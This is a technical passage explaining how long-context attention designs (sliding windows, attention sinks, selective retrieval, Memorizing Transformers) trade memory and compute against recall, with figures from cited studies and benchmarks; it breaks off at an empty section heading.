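# Attention that retrieves relevant past tokens instead of keeping only the most recent ones

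## How attention reads the past, and how recall is measured

Attention is the part of a language model that brings in information from earlier text. A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the standard design, its attention layers go back over all the earlier tokens for every new one. This becomes slow and takes a lot of memory when a text is hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so many models limit how many tokens they read at each step. The simplest limit is a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Other methods use some or all of that limited number for older tokens, chosen for their similarity to what the model is currently processing.

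### Queries, keys and values

A transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, is a stack of layers, and each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies a token's current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and divides by the square root of the vector length $d$. The result is a score for each token, $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

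$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The weights always add up to one, so when one token's share of the total (its attention mass) grows, the combined share of the others shrinks. Because the scores are used as exponents, a token that scores one point above another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and a token that scores ten points above gets about 22,000 times its weight.

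The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so a model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, gives the size of this cache as $2BTLHds$ bytes, where $B$ is the number of texts, $T$ the tokens per text, $L$ the layers, $H$ the stored heads per layer, $d$ the numbers per vector and $s$ the bytes per number. The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. A hypothetical but ordinary model with 32 layers, eight stored heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers and two bytes per number needs 128 KiB per token, or 128 GiB for a text of 1,048,576 tokens. If that model had eight billion parameters, its weights would take only 16 GB. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) states that at one million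 tokens the cache is larger than the weights of most models. Designers can reduce the memory per token by making heads share keys and values or by compressing the vectors, but the cache still grows linearly with the length of the text.

The time needed to read a text grows even faster, with the square of its length. The model compares the first token with one key and the thousandth with a thousand, so reading $T$ tokens takes about $T^2/2$ comparisons per head. A text 128 times longer needs roughly 16,000 times as many. Generating each new token then takes a single pass over the cache, and the time for that pass grows linearly with the length of the text.

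### Spending a fixed budget

If each step can read only 2,048 tokens out of a million, one simple choice is to read the last 2,048. This method, called a sliding window, is predictable and takes little compute. It suits ordinary prose, where the next word depends mostly on the last few sentences.

Alternatively, the model can compress the whole past into a fixed-size state and update it with every token, as state space models such as Mamba do. The computation per token then stays constant as the text gets longer. But everything has to fit into that state, and, as Tan and colleagues point out, no individual past token remains to retrieve. The model can recall a phone number from page three only if the updates happened to preserve it.

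The model can instead keep all the keys and values and, for each query, read only the 2,048 tokens that match it best. How much this gains over a window depends on how often old tokens matter. In *Make Each Token Count*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for text and images, on 98 long dialogues and recorded which past tokens ranked among the top 256 for any later query. In one head that they plot, 13.8% of tokens still ranked in the top 256 at least 4,096 positions after they had appeared, and 3.2% did so after 16,000. So, at least for that head, most old tokens are no longer useful, but a window drops the few that are along with the rest.

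Bui and colleagues use their finding to design an eviction method, which permanently deletes tokens from the cache. Selecting tokens afresh for each query keeps them all stored, so a token that goes unread now can still be read a thousand steps later. This reduces the amount of data read but not the memory used, unless the design reduces that in some other way.

Finding the best 2,048 tokens by comparing the query with every stored key would take as many comparisons as full attention, so most methods use roughly the same shortcut. They divide the past into chunks of consecutive tokens, often 16 to 64, and summarise each chunk in one vector. They score every summary against the query, keep the few chunks with the highest scores (top-k selection), and run ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in those chunks. They also attend to nearby tokens, usually through a small sliding window, because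 almost every step needs local context.

MoBA, one of the designs that Tan and colleagues describe, is about the simplest version of this recipe. It summarizes each chunk as the average of its keys, scores the chunk by the dot product of the query with that average, and always selects the chunk that contains the current token. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 1,048,576 tokens has 16,384 summaries. A head that scores all of them and then reads 32 chunks, or 2,048 tokens, makes 18,432 comparisons instead of about a million. The number of summaries to score still grows with the text, but at one sixty-fourth of the rate. Averaging can also hide a key that matches the query perfectly, because the other 63 keys in its chunk may not match at all.

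### Positions outside the training range

Reading every past token takes more compute and can also reduce accuracy. Full attention often breaks down on inputs longer than the model's training length, the longest input it saw in training, partly because of how models mark each token's position.

The dot product of a query and a key does not itself depend on the positions of the two tokens, so most models add rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. Only the difference between the two angles affects the dot product, so the score also depends on how far apart the tokens are. The frequencies vary widely across pairs. With the common base setting of 10,000, the fastest pair turns one radian per token, while the slowest takes roughly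 50,000 tokens to complete a circle. Training on sequences of 8,192 tokens covers only about a sixth of a circle for the slowest pair. For a key 16,000 tokens back, the angle between that pair in the query and in the key is larger than any that occurred in training.

Recall can fail abruptly beyond the training length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 345 million parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens, with retrieval exercises in 5% of the samples. They then ran a needle test, in which they hid a fact in a long text and asked the model for it at the end. The full-attention model with RoPE scored 100% at 8K tokens and 0% at 16K. They next applied YaRN, which slows the rotations so that long distances fall within the range of angles seen in training, and also sharpens the softmax slightly. Without retraining, the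 model then scored 99% at 16K and 44% at 128K.

Leaving out the position encoding helps only a little with texts longer than those used in training. A model without it can still work out positions, because each token sees only the tokens before it. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compared two models of 1.1 billion parameters trained on 2,048 tokens, one with RoPE and one without position encoding. It used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better). The RoPE model held up to about 10% beyond its training length and the other model to about 20%. At twice the training length, both had collapsed. On a collection of books, perplexity rose from 14.5 to 491 with RoPE and from 14.6 to 327 without.

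One explanation, from Hu and colleagues, is that models overfit to the positions in the training window. They trained small probes to predict a token's absolute position from the internal vectors of a selective-attention model without position encoding. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, positions became easier to predict, while average recall at 128K tokens fell from 42% to 1%. The evidence is a correlation in a handful of small models, but it suggests that positions outside the training window can become unfamiliar even in a model without position encoding.

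### Dilution

Even when a model handles positions well, the softmax leaves less weight for the useful tokens as the context grows. Its weights sum to one, so every additional token takes some share of the total. Researchers call this dilution or dispersion.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention weights must shrink as the number of tokens grows. Suppose all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and let $\delta = M - m$ be their spread. A token's weight is at most $e^M$ divided by a sum of $n$ terms that are each at least $e^m$, so no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. If the spread stays fixed while $n$ grows, this limit falls in proportion to $1/n$. They then showed that the spread is bounded in a transformer, because the vocabulary is finite and each layer turns a bounded set of vectors into another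 bounded set. The result therefore covers every head that attends to the whole text. They also trained a single head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. With 16 items, it concentrated its weight on the largest, but the weights became more even as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

To see the sizes involved, take one relevant key that scores 10 points above $n - 1$ distractors, all of them equal. Its weight is

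$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}$$

The relevant token's attention weight is about 0.73 among 8,192 tokens and 0.02 among 1,048,576. If a selector keeps only 2,048 tokens, including the relevant one, the weight is 0.91. If the selector leaves out the relevant token, its weight is zero, which is worse than the 0.02 from full attention.

A lead of 10 is possible but generous. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in every attention head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model, where it ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, and 5.8 in the larger one, where it reached 32.7. With a lead of 5.7, the relevant token gets under 4% of the weight among 8,192 tokens and about 13% among 2,048.

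The relevant key would need a lead of about 14.9 instead of 10 to keep its weight of 0.73 in the longer text. The difference is the natural logarithm of 128, the factor by which the text has grown. Some corrections therefore multiply the scores by a factor that rises with the logarithm of the length. Hu and colleagues tried one on a full-attention model with HoPE, an encoding that keeps only the faster rotations and so avoids unfamiliar angles. Without the correction, the model's score on the needle test fell gradually, from 99% at 16K to 75% at 32K and 1% at 64K, whereas the RoPE model's score had dropped at once. The entropy of the HoPE model's attention, a measure of how widely the weights spread, rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, which is like going from an even split over 85 tokens to one over nearly 1,200. With the correction, the model scored 100% at 64K and 98% at 128K.

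Experiments by Wang and colleagues separate the two causes in another way. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2 extended their model without position encoding from 2,048 tokens to 4,096, at a perplexity of 16. No factor between 0.8 and 1.4 helped the RoPE model, because its problem came from the rotation angles.

Two possible remedies are to sharpen the softmax or shrink its input. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers both for document collections of up to a million tokens, and shrinks the input by scoring whole documents and admitting only a shortlist. Selecting tokens by relevance also shrinks the input. Under a fixed budget, $n$ stops growing, so the bound on each weight stops falling. This doesn't guarantee that the right tokens are among the $n$ selected. Hu and colleagues found a selective model whose attention stayed concentrated at long range while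 its recall collapsed.

The worked example also treats all distractors as equal, but some do far more harm than others. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence assigning a code to a common noun among different kinds of filler. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 96% to 100% of trials at every length from 8K to 32K tokens. When the filler consisted of sentences in the same format, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. Over 126,473 trials on five models, the attention mass left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while text length explained at most 8%. Liu did not intervene on attention, so the relation is predictive and not shown to be causal, and the largest of the five models had three billion parameters.

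This does not contradict the collapse at 64K that Hu and colleagues saw, because Liu stayed within the lengths that each model supports. Plausibly, training makes a head score relevant tokens far enough above ordinary filler at the lengths it covers, but nothing guarantees that margin at longer lengths.

Liu's result is a problem for selection by similarity. A bound proved by Bui and colleagues implies that ten competing tokens scoring within one point of a single useful token together take at least 79% of the attention weight. A selector that ranks by similarity will discard the neutral filler, which did little harm at familiar lengths. It will keep the competing tokens because they look just like the evidence.

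### Tests of recall

Researchers measure recall mostly with synthetic texts, which can be any length and whose answers a model cannot know from its training. Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test (2023) hid one sentence in a pile of essays. The passkey test (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) is similar but hides a number in repetitive filler. Models soon scored close to perfect on both. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 13 tasks, showed that many of the same models did much worse when the task became slightly harder. Some of its tasks are needle tests with several keys, values or questions. Others cover variable tracking, aggregation (finding the most frequent words in a long list) and question answering over documents padded with irrelevant ones.

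*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) went further towards testing reasoning. It scattered the sentences of each puzzle through the text of real books, using 20 kinds of simple puzzle about people, places and objects, in versions of up to ten million tokens. The invented examples below illustrate the main tests.

| Test | Scattered through a long text | Question at the end | Answer |
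|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | The locker number for the violin is 60318. | What is the locker number for the violin? | 60318 |
| Multi-key needle | The locker number for the violin is 60318. … The locker number for the cello is 27745. | What is the locker number for the cello? | 27745 |
| Variable tracking | A1 = 70452 … A2 = A1 … A3 = A2 | Which variables have the value 70452? | A1, A2, A3 |
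| Aggregation | plum, kettle, plum, harbour, kettle, plum … | Which word occurs most often? | plum |
| BABILong with two facts | Nadia picked up the lantern. … Nadia went down to the cellar. | Where is the lantern? | In the cellar |

The single needle is close to an ideal case for retrieval by similarity, because the question repeats the words of the target sentence, so a high score there is only a minimum requirement. The multi-key version adds the near-copies that hurt performance in Liu's experiments. In variable tracking, only the first line contains the number in the question, and the line about A3 becomes relevant only after the model has connected A2 with A1. A model's scores on these tasks can differ widely. At 64K tokens, the full-attention model with RoPE and YaRN that Hu and colleagues tested scored 74% on the single needle, 58% on the multi-key version and 3% on variable tracking.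 It scored only 42% on variable tracking at 8K, so the task was hard for it even in a shorter context. In aggregation, the answer depends on the whole list, which doesn't fit in any selection of 2,048 tokens.

BABILong shows the same gap between similarity and relevance. Kuratov and colleagues tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate search step picks the passages most similar to the question and gives the model only those. On puzzles that needed two or three facts, accuracy fell below random guessing. The search could find the sentence in which someone picks up an object, because it names the object, but the sentence in which the same person walks to another room shares no content word with the question. Attention that selects inside the model may be able to avoid this problem, because it chooses again in every layer and for every token. Once one layer has found who picked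 up the object, a later layer can search for that person. Whether a given design does this needs testing. The model scores in the RULER and BABILong papers date from 2024 and are now of historical interest, but recall tests of this type are still used. Meta's *Muse Spark* page, for instance, lists results on MRCR, a test with several needles, for texts of up to a million tokens.

Many papers on long contexts also report perplexity, and some report little else. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even guess among ten options. It is a poor measure of recall because it averages over all tokens, and most tokens are predictable from the last few sentences. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2,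 with a window of just 4,096 tokens, reached a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. A sliding-window model can score well even after losing everything outside its window.

Perplexity can also mislead more directly. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports a test of Llama-2-7B on long arithmetic texts with position interpolation, which compresses positions into the range seen in training. At 16,384 tokens, four times the training length, this cut perplexity from over 100 to about 15. But perplexity on the answer digits alone was still about 16, worse than guessing evenly among the ten digits. Measuring perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant text, as a variant called LongPPL does, fixes much of this problem. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), LongPPL tracks performance on long-context tasks well,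 while ordinary perplexity correlates with that performance only weakly.

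## Sliding windows: keeping the most recent tokens

Sliding-window attention computes queries, keys and values as usual. Before the softmax, a mask sets the score of every token outside the window to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. With a window of $W$ tokens, the token at position $i$ attends to positions $i-W+1$ through $i$.

The best-known example among open models is Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023, *Mistral 7B*). With that window, reading a text of 1,048,576 tokens takes about $T \times W$ comparisons per head, 128 times fewer than the $T^2/2$ needed without a window.

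The memory stops growing too. A rolling cache has $W$ slots, and the model writes the key and value of token $i$ into slot $i \bmod W$, overwriting those of the token $W$ positions earlier. With four slots and the text "Rain fell on the old roof", the first four words fill the cache, then "old" replaces "Rain" and "roof" replaces "fell". Mistral 7B needs 128 KiB per token, like the hypothetical model in the previous section, so its full cache takes 512 MiB however long the text is.

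Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, checked this on a single 16 GB graphics card. Mistral's cache stopped growing at 512 MiB, and generating a token took 82 milliseconds at both 4K and 64K tokens of context. For Qwen2.5-7B, which uses full attention, the time rose from 56 to 185 milliseconds, although about half of that increase came from software that copied the whole cache at every step.

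### How far stacked windows reach

A token outside the window can still affect the output because the layers are stacked. Suppose a name appears at position 1,000. In the first layer, attention can copy some information about the name into the vector at position 5,000. In the second layer, it can copy some of that information into the vector at position 9,000. Each layer extends the reach by up to $W-1$ positions, so the maximum reach after $L$ layers is $L(W-1)$, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) derives. For Mistral 7B this gives 131,040 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues cite a "theoretical attention span" of about 131K.

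But the token at 9,000 never compares its query with the name's key. It gets only the information that the token at 5,000 passed on, and that token copied it before the question about the name appeared.

There is also an argument that little gets through. In MIT Han Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, Guangxuan Xiao argues that the effective reach is on the order of one window, whatever the depth. A layer adds the output of attention to the vector that a token already has, and the old vector usually dominates. lxyuan0420, in *Stacking SWA Notes*, goes through the argument with numbers. If the old vector keeps a share $\alpha = 0.95$ at each layer, attention contributes 0.05. Information from a distance $d$ has to pass through attention about $d/W$ times, so its influence is roughly

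$$(1-\alpha)^{d/W}$$

That is 5% after one window, 0.25% after two and 0.0125% after three. It drops to 1% at about 1.5 windows. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.5 windows as the practical reach, citing Xiao.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only a single route. With 32 layers, there are 496 ways to choose the two layers at which information moves. Under the same assumptions, all the routes with exactly two moves together supply about 27% of the final vector. But that 27% is a blend of up to 8,000 tokens, so a single fact among them is still very faint unless some head picks it out. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) also describes an effective reach that grows much more slowly than the number of layers. A trained model may still have learned to pass on exactly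 the right information, and only measurement can show whether it has.

### Where Mistral's recall stops

Kannekanti and colleagues ran that measurement on the original Mistral 7B (version 0.1) with a passkey test. Each trial hid a different five-digit number, stated twice in one short passage. The second mention was 3,600 to 4,600 tokens from the end of the prompt, with positions about 10 tokens apart around the window's edge. The prompts were 8K tokens long in 90 trials and 16K in 44.

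Mistral recalled the number in all 72 trials where it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens back. There were no trials in between, so the limit is somewhere in that gap, which includes the window size of 4,096. When the number was just past the limit, the model usually answered with a string like 1234567890.

To check whether the mask caused the failures, they ran the same weights without the window. The model then recalled the number in all 59 trials at 8K tokens, the longest context that Jiang and colleagues list for it, including at every distance where the windowed version had failed.

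At 16K and 32K tokens, the result reversed. Without the window, the model failed all 30 trials and produced repetitive nonsense, even when the number was only about 1,650 tokens from the end. With the window, it recalled all six numbers that lay inside the window. The likely reason, as in the previous section, is that RoPE breaks down at distances that did not occur in training, and the window keeps the model from attending across such distances. Kannekanti and colleagues did not isolate that mechanism, but the window clearly protected the model here, although it also removed everything older than 4,096 tokens.

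The windowed model failed all 92 trials with the number outside the window, including those from an earlier series at fixed positions. Its theoretical reach of 131K tokens therefore didn't help with exact recall in this test. It may help more with vaguer information, such as a text's topic or language, but a passkey test doesn't measure that. The study also covers only one windowed model and one kind of filler.

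### Attention sinks

Mistral was trained with its window, but putting a window on a model trained with full attention can break it, even for ordinary text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020.

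When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four words of a novel with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the first tokens matter mostly because of their position. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one even when no earlier token is useful. During training, models learn to put the excess attention on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks. In all but the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, the first token often received more than half of the attention from a token 4,096 positions later.

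This is why dropping the sink does so much damage. If the sink holds 60% of the weight, removing it multiplies all the other weights by 2.5, and a head that would have added almost nothing now adds a strong mixture of irrelevant tokens. The layers above then receive vectors unlike any in their training. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* cites a related account by Barbero and colleagues, who argue that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from blending into each other across many layers.

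Models vary in how badly they break with a plain window. With a window of 2,048 tokens, Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only to 17.9, compared with 12.1 with a sink, while MPT-7B's went from 15 to 460. Xiao and colleagues also trained three small models from scratch, and the one trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample later needed only that token plus the window. The windowed Mistral model still recalled nearby numbers in prompts of 32K tokens, long after the first tokens had left its cache, which indirectly supports the idea that training determines how badly a model breaks.

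StreamingLLM fixes this by keeping four initial tokens alongside the window, and it needs no retraining. It also numbers tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the text, so the rotation angles stay in the range seen during training.

### Stable perplexity, lost facts

With StreamingLLM, perplexity stayed stable over texts of four million tokens. The model attends only to the sinks and the last one or two thousand tokens, so this stability doesn't show that it remembers the whole text. It predicts the millionth token about as well as the five-thousandth because it has the same amount of recent text for both.

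Losing distant facts barely changes a model's perplexity. If one token in a thousand depends on a fact outside the window, and losing that fact lowers the token's probability from 50% to 0.1%, the average negative log-probability rises by about 0.006, which moves a perplexity of 10 to 10.06. That change would be hard to see on a chart, even though the model would now wrongly answer every question that depends on those facts.

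Xiao and colleagues measured this loss in an appendix. They fed lines of information to a version of Llama-2-7B extended to 32K tokens, and repeatedly asked about a line a fixed distance back. With 2,048 tokens in the cache, accuracy was 75% at a distance of 1,840 tokens and 0% at 2,300. Doubling the cache moved the drop to between 3,450 and 4,600 tokens. A cache of 16,384 tokens extended recall to 13,800 tokens, but accuracy there was only 28.5%. They state that the method does not extend a model's memory and is poorly suited to summarising long documents.

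### How well a small window does

A window with sinks is still hard to beat for a fixed amount of memory. The main alternative is linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that lets the model add all past keys and values into a fixed-size state. Several groups have converted existing models to linear attention with some further training. In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) point out that most papers on these conversions compare the converted models only with windows that lack sinks, which fail for the reason above. They applied a window with four sinks to the same base models, without any training.

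On six tests of knowledge and common sense, a 64-token window kept 99.0% of the original models' average score. The best conversion method, QRWKV6, kept 99.1% after training on 350 to 700 million tokens. The window had the best average on 9 of 11 base models, but one of those wins is doubtful. The windowed scores for QwQ-32B equal the original's to the decimal on all six tests, which suggests that the mask was not active. These tests also require little memory. When the model had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems, a 64-token window scored close to zero, and the model recovered a good part of the ability only with a 512-token window.

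The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and QRWKV7, a conversion of the same model. The window is 512 tokens, except on MMLU, where it is 64.

| Test | Full attention | Window with sinks | QRWKV7 (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.2 | 70.3 | 65.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 64.0 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
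| RULER | 98.6 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| BABILong at 16K tokens | 61.0 | 44.2 | 45.2 |

Linear attention scored higher on code and slightly higher on BABILong, but the 512-token window had the higher average on both the two generation tasks and the long-context benchmarks for every base model. Its lead was largest over LoLCATs, a conversion that takes less compute and combines linear attention with a window. On Llama-3.1-8B with a 256-token window, LoLCATs scored 3% on five BABILong tasks at 4K tokens, compared with 15% for the window with sinks. Full attention scored 60%, so both methods are weak on long texts. The comparison covers only converted models, and Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues leave open how more training would change the ranking.

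Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token window answered 9% to 17% of questions correctly on 4K-token needle tests, although the window covers only 3% of the text. If the needles were spread evenly, some answers must have come from outside the window, presumably through intermediate tokens. Mistral showed no sign of this, but it is hard to say why because the models, filler texts and window sizes all differ.

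### Keeping the prompt

Four initial tokens are enough to stabilise the softmax, but keeping more of the start of an input can help because it often contains the instructions. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B scored 11.6 when Xiao and colleagues kept four initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones, and 18.2 when they split the same 3,500-token cache evenly between the beginning and the end of the input.

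Muennighoff and colleagues apply the idea to models that reason at length before they answer. Their method, Prefix Sliding, keeps the whole prompt and a window of recent tokens, and discards the reasoning in between. A prompt of 100 tokens with a window of 4,096 never needs more than 4,196 tokens in memory. This suits step-by-step reasoning, where later steps depend mainly on the results of earlier calculations. When they plotted attention in Qwen3-1.7B during a competition mathematics problem, most of it fell on the first and latest tokens.

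Without any training, Prefix Sliding matched full attention at about three times the speed. It doesn't make individual tokens better, but it lets the model produce more of them in the same time. On the competition problems of AIME 2025, a plain window soon stopped improving with more thinking time because the model could no longer attend to the problem it was solving. Two other methods, which restart the context at intervals with either a summary or the last few hundred tokens, did reasonably well but have to process the carried-over text twice. With reinforcement learning added, Prefix Sliding allowed reasoning of more than 100,000 tokens.

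This rule chooses tokens by position, keeping those at the beginning and the end, so it fails when the important ones are in the middle. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it needed a window of 16,384 tokens to match full attention. The model would begin a function, write thousands of tokens of reasoning in comments, and then continue the code after the start of the function had left the window. Muennighoff and colleagues also see no obvious place to keep a user's later instructions in a long conversation, and a large file can push everything else out of the window.

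### Mixing windows with other layers

Most current models that use sliding windows apply them in only some layers. The other layers carry information over long distances, and the window size affects how well those layers learn to do so.

In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models that alternate window layers with xLSTM layers, which keep a fixed-size state, and varied the window from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The model with the longest window had the best perplexity but the worst recall. At 131K tokens, eight times the training length, it found almost none of the needles in single-needle tests, while models with windows of 128 to 512 tokens found around 30%. Averaged over all needle tests and lengths, the model with the 128-token window scored 16 percentage points higher than the one with the 2,048-token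 window.

Their explanation is that a window of 2,048 tokens covers most of the dependencies in the training text, so the model handles them with the more precise window layers and the xLSTM layers get little training in retaining information. A short window forces the model to use the xLSTM layers. Short windows aren't enough for good recall by themselves, since a model with only 128-token windows in its 24 layers did poorly.

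A very short window also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary tasks. So Cabannes and colleagues switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens during training, and used only the long window for the last 10%. The resulting model had better perplexity than any fixed-window model, and recalled needles about as well as the 128-token model. On more realistic long-text benchmarks the results were mixed. When they replaced xLSTM with another kind of linear layer, the fixed long window did better on two of the benchmarks.

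They saw the same harm from long windows in models that alternate window layers with full attention, as large models commonly do. Zhang (2026), in *The Sparse Attention Landscape*, puts the usual ratio at one full layer for every five to seven window layers, though Google's Gemma 2 alternates the two. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo also mix them, and Raschka adds Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. In such a model, a window layer can use information from distant text that a full layer below it has already brought forward.

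Zhang notes that MiniMax reported a failure with pure window attention for its M2 model. *InfiX-V1* (2026) used three window layers for each full-attention layer, but simply swapping in the window layers hurt performance, even with a sink. Giving the window layers more key and value heads brought a 16-billion-parameter test model close to the performance of full attention, and using larger heads in those layers raised it above that level. This extra capacity takes little memory because a window layer stores only a few thousand tokens.

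However, any layers that keep full attention limit the savings. If the 32-layer model from the previous section kept full attention in one layer out of four and used a 4,096-token window in the rest, its cache for a million tokens would shrink from 128 GiB to a little over 32 GiB. The 24 window layers would use less than 0.4 GiB of that. The eight full layers would use the rest and would still compare every query with a million keys.

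## Memorizing Transformers and Landmark Attention: looking up old tokens in a store

Two papers describe models that store the keys and values a sliding window would discard, so that each new query can fetch the ones that match it. The model in *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) looks up individual tokens, while Landmark Attention, introduced in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023), looks up whole chunks.

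Other methods had chosen past tokens by similarity before either paper. Reformer, which Tan and colleagues describe, used hashing to sort similar queries and keys into the same buckets. kNN-LM (2019) searched a database for similar contexts, but used them only to adjust the final prediction of the next word. Memorizing Transformers put the search inside an attention layer and gave it a store of up to 262,000 tokens.

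### One entry per token

Wu and colleagues' standard model has 12 layers and reads a document in segments of 512 tokens. Only the ninth layer has a store. When the model finishes a segment, each head in that layer appends its keys and values to its own store and drops the oldest entries if the store is full. The model starts each new document with an empty store.

For each token, a head in the ninth layer first computes ordinary attention over the local context. It then uses the same query to find the 32 stored keys with the highest dot products, which is called a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) lookup. To save time the search is approximate and finds about 90% of the true top 32. A second softmax over the retrieved keys gives a second output, and a gate mixes the two:

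$$o = g \, o_{\text{store}} + (1-g)\, o_{\text{local}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

Here $b$ is a single number learned for each head. It does not depend on the text, so after training, a head with $g = 0.9$ takes 90% of its output from the store for every token, even when the store holds nothing useful for that token. The second softmax can't correct this, because its weights add up to one even when all 32 matches are poor. Mohtashami and Jaggi criticise the gate for this. The damage is limited, since the other 11 layers attend only to local text, and Wu and colleagues found that most heads in the ninth layer learned to rely almost entirely on the store.

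Retrieved keys carry no position information. This avoids the unfamiliar rotation angles described earlier, but it also removes the positional signal for which of two retrieved tokens came first.

### No gradients into the store

In training, a model adjusts its weights by working backwards from each prediction error to the computations that contributed to it. Memorizing Transformers stops this process at the store. If a query retrieves the wrong token, training can change how the model forms queries, but not how it formed the stored key. Following the error back through tens of thousands of old tokens would require keeping or redoing their computations, which would make a large store impractical.

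Reusing old keys also causes a problem during training, because the model updates its weights after every segment. By the time it has read 65,536 tokens of a book, the first keys in the store were computed with weights that are 128 updates old, and new queries may not match them well. Wu and colleagues normalise queries and keys to keep their magnitudes comparable, but the directions can still drift. They found that training from scratch with a large store sometimes gave worse results than starting with 8,192 tokens and enlarging the store later, and they suggest this drift as a possible cause. The problem doesn't arise once the model is in use, because its weights are then fixed.

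### What the store adds

Wu and colleagues measured perplexity on several kinds of long text. The table shows models with a local context of 512 tokens and a cache of the previous 512.

| Store | Mathematics papers (arXiv) | Books (PG-19) | Code (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 12.34 | 2.26 |
| 8,192 tokens | 2.37 | 11.93 | 2.03 |
| 65,536 tokens | 2.31 | 11.62 | 1.87 |

On the mathematics papers, training the 8,192-token model for another 20,000 steps with a store of 262,000 tokens lowered perplexity from 2.37 to 2.26. A small store also helped. Without the extra cache, a model with 512 local tokens and 1,536 stored tokens scored 2.61, compared with 2.69 for a model with 2,048 local tokens. This comparison favours the store somewhat, because the 2,048-token model had no earlier text available at the start of each segment.

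The benefit persisted in models of up to eight billion parameters. On the mathematics papers, a model with an 8,192-token store matched an ordinary transformer with five times as many parameters. Existing models could also learn to use a store. Wu and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model for 500,000 steps without a store, then added one that held 65,536 tokens. Another 20,000 steps of training closed 85% of the gap to a model trained with a store from the beginning.

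The design was not very sensitive to its settings. Retrieving 128 or 256 tokens worked about as well as retrieving 32, and adding a store to a second layer did not improve results further. The store worked best in a layer near the middle of the stack.

Wu and colleagues looked at the tokens whose predictions improved most with a larger store to see what the model retrieved. These were mainly rare words, such as proper names, citations and function names, whose earlier uses lay outside the local context. When a formal proof referred to a lemma, the model could retrieve the lemma's definition. The lookup therefore fetched specific old facts, but the paper has no needle-in-a-haystack test to measure how often it succeeds.

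### Repairing the lookup

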